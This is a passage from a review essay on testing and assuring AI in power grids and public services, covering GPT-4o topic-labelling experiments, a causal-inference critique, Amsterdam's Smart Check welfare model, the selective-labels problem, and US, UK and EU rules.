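All the certificates come from benchmark grids with computer-generated loads. The largest of these grids has 88 generators, while ERCOT manages about 1,250 generating units. ERCOT lists machine learning for optimal power flow only as a potential use. Stewart and colleagues report that the industry is still cautious about letting AI control a grid without human involvement. The models in everyday use mostly forecast, detect faults or help staff find information, and the evidence for them comes from trials and operating records.

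Stewart and colleagues cite Entergy Louisiana, which uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are about to fail. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and spared customers more than 48,000 minutes without power. These figures are harder to interpret than a forecast error because nobody knows which of the replaced transformers would have failed. If only half would have, the system prevented about 268 outages. Inspecting the transformers after removal would give a better estimate.

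The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, has a better opportunity to test an AI tool. It is working with Hitachi and NVIDIA on one to speed up the studies a new power plant needs before it connects to the grid. These studies take 18 to 27 months, and the operator hopes to shorten them by up to 80 percent. Applicants will still be able to choose a conventional study. If the operator ran both kinds of study on a random sample of applications, it could count how often the AI tool missed a problem engineers found. Leaving the choice to applicants would make the comparison less reliable, since those with simple projects might prefer the faster route.

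California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that reads reports of equipment outages, links them to weather and grid data, and summarizes the likely effects. The operator could test it by running it on old reports whose effects are already known.

For models that act on the grid, Stewart and colleagues recommend tests in a detailed simulator followed by gradual field trials. They warn that simulated data leave out unusual events the researchers didn't think of, and that inaccuracies in a simulation can add up to an error of about 10 percent. If the simulator shows 190 megawatts on a line with a limit of 200, the real flow could be 209. The certificates are likewise only as accurate as the grid model they use.

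Data and staff are more immediate obstacles. ERCOT describes much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access, and says that few of its employees are prepared to develop machine-learning tools. Wrong input data caused most of the pricing errors in its electricity market, and some errors may have gone unnoticed for more than six months under the current rule-based checks. ERCOT is developing a machine-learning tool to find them sooner. It also blames slow adoption partly on models that are hard to explain, and expects methods such as SHAP to be crucial in building trust. Given Bilodeau and colleagues' results, however, an operator can't rely on SHAP values to predict how a forecast will respond to a hotter day.

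Small utilities usually buy products with a model already inside, and Stewart and colleagues note that they often lack the bargaining power to ask for changes. A utility without that power is unlikely to get the model weights it would need for a certificate, but it can still run its own records through the product or check each proposed plan with a conventional solver.

Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI to manage grid operations, speed up connection studies and support operators in real time. A tool that advises operators within seconds leaves them little time to check its answers, so it needs stronger evidence before release than one that helps with a study lasting months.

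### Accountability and audit trails

In *Being Accountable is Smart*, Volkova, Hatamian and colleagues (2024) also treat the time available for human oversight as important. Forecasts usually arrive early enough for people to question them, but software that controls voltage or responds to faults may act before anyone can intervene. They argue that the EU AI Act doesn't clearly cover such software. The Act's strict rules apply to "safety components" of the electricity supply, which it defines as parts that protect the system but are not necessary for it to function. Voltage control protects the system but is also necessary for it to function, so it may fall outside the definition. If they are right, the more a grid depends on an AI system, the easier it would be for the supplier to argue that the strict rules don't apply.

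Volkova and colleagues propose additional EU rules for the power sector that would require developers to identify risks at every stage, from planning and training to operation, and link each risk to a responsible party. For a power-flow network, this could mean naming who decides that loads will stay between 60 and 100 percent and who must withdraw the network when a line is out of service.

In the United States, Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector in 2025, and they doubted that rules could keep pace with adoption. They recommended matching safeguards to the consequences of an error. Software that disconnects lines automatically may need a conventional fallback and manual control, while more automation is acceptable in a customer's energy report. Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO*, a free online tool, applies this idea in a self-assessment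 for grid operators. It scores the risk of a planned use from 1 to 45, considers nine kinds of consequence, including safety and continuity of service, and suggests controls proportionate to the risk. Its use is voluntary. The tool relies on the operator's own answers and doesn't test the model, though it can reveal that a utility has no fallback plan.

New York audited utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in their "growing dependency" on it, according to a report in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of news stories. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) reported in October that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit were limiting wider use. Auditors need records, but one expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to trace the information a system had used, the actions it took or the reasons for them.

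A power-flow network would need only a short record of the loads, the grid layout, the network's version and proposed plan, the result of the solver's check, and any change the operator made. A year of such records would show how often the loads left the certified range and how often the grid layout differed from the one in the proof.

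## Evidence from public policy and public services

Public bodies use AI to summarize evidence for policymakers, to predict what a policy will do, and to select people or cases for attention. Testers first have to decide what a correct output would be, because these tasks have no physical limit to check outputs against, such as the maximum load on a power line.

| Use | Correct output | What the public body can observe |
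|---|---|---|
| Summarizing evidence | The category or summary that a careful reader would give the same text | The judgments of human readers, who sometimes disagree |
| Predicting a policy's effect | The difference between what happens with the policy and what would have happened without it | Only one of the two |
| Selecting people or cases | The cases that really need attention, with mistakes spread fairly | Outcomes of the cases that someone looked into |

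### Sorting questions from Parliament

A government office might use a language model to count which subjects members of Parliament raise most often. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested how dependable such a count would be. Yorke had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 Prime Minister's Questions from 1997 to 2008 into 21 topics. She compared its labels with the human coders' labels in the Comparative Agendas Project, an academic dataset.

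Yorke used eight configurations that a competent team might choose. The default gave the model descriptions of the topics, a coding rule and six examples. Others left out the examples, stated the historical period or asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy, measured as agreement with the human coders, ranged from 68.2 to 70.3 percent, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet 24.3 percent of the questions did not receive the same label in all eight configurations. Underspecified models also produce different outputs with equal scores, but here only the set-up changed. The table covers the 1,199 questions that all eight configurations labeled.

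| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| All eight gave the human coders' label | 717 |
| Some gave the human coders' label | 215 |
| All eight gave the same label, but not the coders' | 191 |
| The labels varied and none was the coders' | 76 |

Because the configurations share one model, their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. The 191 questions in the third row aren't necessarily mistakes, though, since some questions have two defensible labels. For example, in 2006 an MP asked for support for women facing violence from their partners, and described a refuge in financial crisis and women at risk of homelessness. The human coders and five configurations chose Law and Crime, while three configurations chose Social Welfare.

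A team could report a better score without improving the classifier by keeping only the 908 questions on which all configurations agree. The default configuration's accuracy then rises from 69.6 to 79.0 percent, because it was right on only about 40 percent of the removed questions. The filter also removes half of the questions about Public Lands.

Yorke also simulated a rule that sends uncertain labels to a human reviewer. The software flags a label if the model gives no topic code a probability of at least 0.99. In the default configuration, it flags 36.0 percent of the labels, and the rest are 83.6 percent accurate. By those figures, reviewers would see about two thirds of the labels that differ from the human coding. Across all eight configurations, the share of labels flagged ranges from 0.9 to 41.0 percent. It is 0.9 percent when the model reasons step by step first, and reviewers would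 see fewer than ten of the nearly 380 labels that differ from the human coding. The software may then be reading the probabilities before the model reaches its final answer, so they may not describe that answer. A public body that copied the rule without noticing this would send very few labels to reviewers.

One UK testing framework gives an example pass mark in which reviewers find more than 80 percent of sampled outputs acceptable. If "acceptable" meant agreement with the human coders, the default would fail with 69.6 percent. It would fall just short with 79.0 percent without the disputed questions, and pass with 83.6 percent on the labels that the review rule does not send to people. The last figure is fair to use only if people check the other 36 percent of labels.

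For a minister, the totals may matter more than individual labels. Yorke weighted the results to match the full set of 9,061 questions, and the same five topics were the largest in all eight configurations. But in three of them, International Affairs overtook Government Operations as the largest topic. Small topics can almost disappear. The eight configurations gave 480 labels to 60 Public Lands questions, and 440 of these differed from the human coding. Most of the 440 were International Affairs or Government Operations.

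Even an unchanged set-up gives different answers from run to run. Yorke ran the default five times on one day in September 2026, at the setting meant to minimize randomness. On average, two runs differed on 2.78 percent of labels, and 65 questions changed label at least once. The other configurations had differed from the default on 5.0 to 11.6 percent of labels, but those runs were five months earlier, and the provider may have changed the model in between.

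The experiment covers one task and one old model, and the results survive for only eight of the original 17 configurations. The sample gives most topics equal weight. Government Operations makes up 17.4 percent of all questions but 5 percent of the sample, so accuracy on the full set of questions could be higher or lower than on the sample. Newer models may well do better, but most of these checks only require querying the model, so a public body can repeat them on whatever model it uses.

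Yorke then examined 37 UK and EU documents to see whether official rules would require such checks. Both sets call for testing and human oversight but leave important choices about measures and pass marks to the organizations. A guide from several national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, and the EU AI Act requires consistent performance from high-risk systems, but the passages she cites set no common measure of agreement between runs. None of them specifically addresses the effect of dropping disputed cases. The UK documents emphasize checks by the body that uses a system, while the EU documents place more duties on the provider. Yorke used AI to help code the documents and checked every entry herself, but she reports no comparison with a second coder. The documents also describe what organizations should do, and actual practice may differ.

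### Estimating what a law achieved

Nobody can check a predicted policy effect against a human label, because a state that passes a law can't also show what would have happened without it. In *AI Assurance using Causal Inference*, Svetovidov, Rahman and Batarseh borrow a method from medicine and treat a law as a treatment. Let Y₁ be a state's outcome with the law and Y₀ its outcome without it. For states with characteristics *x*, the conditional average treatment effect is

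CATE(x) = E[Y₁ | x] − E[Y₀ | x]

where E stands for an average. Averaging this over all states gives the average treatment effect.

Suppose 20 states consider a broadband law. Eight of the ten large states and two of the ten small ones pass it. The table gives the average number of new internet users per state.

| | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Large states | 230,000 | 200,000 |
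| Small states | 50,000 | 40,000 |

States with the law gain 194,000 users on average and the others gain 72,000, a difference of 122,000. Most of this difference comes from the size of the states. Comparing states of similar size gives an effect of 30,000 for large states and 10,000 for small ones, so the average effect is 20,000.

The comparison depends on three assumptions:

- Ignorability means that no unmeasured factor influences both the law and the outcome. If states with growing technology industries pass more laws and would gain more users anyway, the estimate is too high.
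- Common support, or overlap, means that every kind of state has some chance of passing the law and some chance of not passing it. If all ten large states had passed it, the data couldn't show how large states do without it.
- The stable unit treatment value assumption means that one state's outcome doesn't depend on another state's law. It fails if a law in one state draws a network company away from its neighbor.

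The researchers applied the method to American technology laws. They describe their data as an internet-speed dataset, but the outcome they analyze is the number of internet users in the year after a law. They estimated each state's probability of passing a law in a given year and matched cases with similar probabilities. They found that a law adds 828,407 users on average. When they replaced the real laws with random ones as a placebo, the effect fell to 2,876 users. They concluded that the model was consistent.

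The placebo test is weaker than it looks. Randomly assigned laws are unrelated to a state's size, so the test removes the false part of an effect along with the true part. In the 20-state example, the misleading difference of 122,000 would also average out to about zero.

The estimate itself is hard to believe because it exceeds Alaska's entire online population of about half a million. In the records the paper prints, Alabama passed technology laws in 2014 and 2016 and gained about 0.3 million users each time, from the year before the law to the year after. Arizona passed none in 2015 and gained 0.8 million. State size may again be the cause, because the researchers adjusted for spending and population density but not for population. They also lacked user numbers for 2017 and copied those from 2016, so the outcome for every 2016 law is the user count from the year it passed. They also counted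 Alabama as untreated in 2015, although its 2014 law was presumably still in force.

A better causal estimate could still be a useful check on an AI model. If a model predicts 122,000 new users from the broadband law and a careful comparison gives 20,000, the model has probably learned that large states pass more laws.

### Does overlap make decisions fair?

*AI Assurance using Causal Inference* also proposes using overlap on its own to address fairness and ethics, because it ensures diversity in who receives which treatment. But overlap is too weak for this. Suppose a welfare office receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and 100 in each group contain serious errors. It investigates 5 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second, at random. Everyone has some chance of being investigated and some chance of avoiding it, so overlap holds. Yet the office investigates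 about 45 applications without serious errors in the first group and about 450 in the second.

Fair treatment doesn't require overlap either. An office that investigates every applicant who leaves out a bank statement, and nobody else, violates overlap but applies the same rule to both groups. The researchers describe overlap as an absence of bias in treatment decisions, which would be a fairness condition, but their formula requires only that each probability be above zero.

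Overlap provides information about fairness. Because the first office investigated some people at random in both groups, it can estimate how common errors are in each and see that its tenfold difference in investigation rates is unjustified. Offices that investigate only suspicious cases don't have that information.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and make unannounced home visits, and more than half of the investigations find no wrongdoing. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits,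 but not gender, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how it reaches a score.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares several measures of fairness. For the first version of the model, its figures give these results:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
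| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the third measure, the model was biased against Dutch applicants, and by the others it was biased against non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

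No model that makes mistakes can equalize all four measures. The figures imply that about 470 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants in these data needed investigation, compared with 597 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. Suppose the model flagged 400 people per 1,000 in each group, 150 of them wrongly. The first three measures would be equal, but the model would have flagged 150 of the 530 Dutch applicants who did not need investigation (28 percent) and 150 of the 403 such non-Dutch applicants (37 percent). A perfect model would wrongly flag nobody and would also narrow the gap in the first row from 18 points to 13, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

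Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts investigated those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organizations do, and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

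The developers then reweighted the training data. Among cases that deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and they did the opposite among cases that didn't. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost equal shares of wrongful flags, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, now marks the model as out of use but still says that it treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff.

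In the 2023 pilot, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €535,000.

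Chance may explain part of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men and 18.3 percent of the women. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from slightly below zero to 7 percentage points. If both rates were twice as high, the interval would run from 2 to 11 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

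The large number of flags has a more obvious cause. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If half of all cases deserve investigation, a probability of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 to 1. If only 7 percent do, the same evidence gives odds of 1.27 × 7/93, or a probability of about 9 percent. Raising the cutoff would have reduced the number of flags, but wouldn't necessarily have removed the bias.

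Some critics thought that no test could justify the system. Amsterdam consulted a council that included welfare recipients. By contrast, neither trial of Kim and colleagues' third-party process included affected communities, though one concerned housing assistance. The Amsterdam council opposed the project, partly because only about 3 percent of applications are fraudulent. When fraud is that rare, even a fairly accurate model flags mostly honest people. Pulitzer Center reports that a data scientist from the project replied that stopping it returned the city to a process with its own biases. Both points have merit, because the pilot gave no good reason to prefer the model, and caseworkers' bias remains whether or not the city uses one.

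### Outcomes known only for investigated cases

Amsterdam's training data contained outcomes only for people whom someone had chosen to investigate, which researchers call the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem in a project on small loans. The records showed whether borrowers repaid loans that loan officers had approved but the model would have refused, but there was no such outcome for loans that the officers had refused and the model would have approved.

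Suppose caseworkers investigate 100 of 1,000 applications and find errors in 50. A new model would also flag 100. Caseworkers had already investigated 40 of these and found errors in 30, so the model was right about 75 percent of those 40, compared with the caseworkers' 50 percent overall. Nobody knows how many of the other 60 contain errors. If none do, the model is right 30 percent of the time, and if all do, 90 percent. Collecting more records in the same way wouldn't narrow this range.

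Missed errors are even harder to count. In the figures from Lighthouse Reports, an applicant whom the model didn't flag counts as correctly left alone if caseworkers also saw no need to investigate, even if both overlooked an error. This affects the last measure in the table, which uses the total number of blameless applicants, but not the city's chosen measure of fairness, which uses outcomes only for flagged people.

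Hidden outcomes can make it impossible to rank two models. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which the records show outcomes for 25 percent of cases, half yes and half no. One model always predicts no and another always predicts yes, so each is wrong on half of the known cases. If every hidden outcome is no, the first model is wrong on 12.5 percent of all cases and the second on 87.5 percent. If every hidden outcome is yes, the figures are reversed.

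Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that some measures of disparity can't be determined without further assumptions. Its solution is to fill in missing outcomes with predictions from similar known cases. This works if the records contain everything relevant that influenced the original decisions. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, a caseworker became suspicious because of something an applicant said on the phone and didn't write it down.

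Mansouri's method instead lets the user limit how much the odds of an outcome may differ between known and hidden cases that look alike. If half of the known cases have errors and the odds may differ by at most a factor of two, between a third and two thirds of the hidden cases have errors. Choosing the limit is difficult for welfare, because caseworkers investigate the cases that worry them. If 50 percent of investigated applications had errors but only 5 percent of similar uninvestigated ones did, the odds would differ by a factor of 19.

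Random investigations provide stronger evidence. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a paper on insurance, cites an earlier correction for selection bias that relied on randomly investigated claims. If a city investigated 300 unflagged applications at random and found no errors, it could set an upper limit of about 1 percent on the error rate among all unflagged applications. But it would have to investigate 300 people it had no reason to suspect. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which would have avoided selective labels but was much more intrusive.

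A city could also choose more carefully which outcomes to uncover. Mansouri hid known loan repayments and then recovered about 16 percent of them, starting with those that could most change the result. This removed a median of 61 percent of the uncertainty, compared with 16 percent when he chose them at random. The advantage depends on choosing the right limit for the cases that stay hidden.

If people make the final decisions, a randomized trial can compare their work with and without AI, even when many outcomes remain unknown. Suppose a city randomly divides 2,000 applications between two teams. Each investigates 100, and the team without AI finds 50 errors while the team with AI finds 60. On average, the two halves contain the same number of errors, so the team with AI also missed about ten fewer, although nobody knows how many either team missed. D'Amour explains that such a trial can't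 measure exactly how a model would perform alone, but it can narrow the range of possible results.

### What governments require

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, sets rules for US federal agencies. It counts AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* lists seven minimum practices for such uses, beginning with testing before deployment, an impact assessment and ongoing monitoring. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces these rules and the Biden administration's earlier ones to the same decade of advocacy.

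A federal model that selected benefit claims for investigation would probably qualify as high-impact. A count of topics for a briefing probably wouldn't, even if it influenced a policy affecting millions of people. The memo addresses federal agencies, so a city with its own welfare model would need other rules.

The UK relies mostly on guidance. In its AI Playbook, the government asks public bodies to identify objective measures for assessing outputs and to have people validate high-risk decisions, but it sets no common threshold. Public bodies also publish transparency records, though the template lets them leave the model's specification blank for some off-the-shelf products. Existing law still applies, and a discriminatory system could lead to action under equality law. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond the Questionnaire*, finds that UK practice is strongest before deployment, but in Amsterdam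 the reversed bias appeared only in live use. The paper proposes that departments record what normal operation looks like in the first weeks of live use so that they can detect later changes.

The EU AI Act is binding, but many of its duties don't apply yet. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against measures and thresholds set in advance, and state their accuracy in the instructions. Public bodies and others that use these systems must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the systems, and suspend use under specified risk conditions. Some public uses also require registration and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) lists delays in technical standards and national arrangements among the reasons.

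| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Article 6(1) | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Most transparency duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for Annex III, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date for products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that bans on certain practices and the rules for general-purpose models already apply. However, providers of general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

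Annex III includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so the strict rules for these components also start on December 2, 2027. Forecasting software that only helps a utility schedule its power plants is probably not a safety component. Software that disconnects overloaded lines may be one, but Volkova and colleagues argue that voltage control may fall outside the definition.

A model like Amsterdam's would probably come under Annex III as well, because it affects access to public benefits. For many of the uses listed there, the provider assesses its own system, and a city that builds a model for its own use can be the provider. The city would then choose the measures, set the thresholds and judge the results. Yorke found that the UK and EU documents don't consistently require organizations to report which cases a test left out, so readers of the city's results might not learn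 that the test covered only applications someone had investigated.
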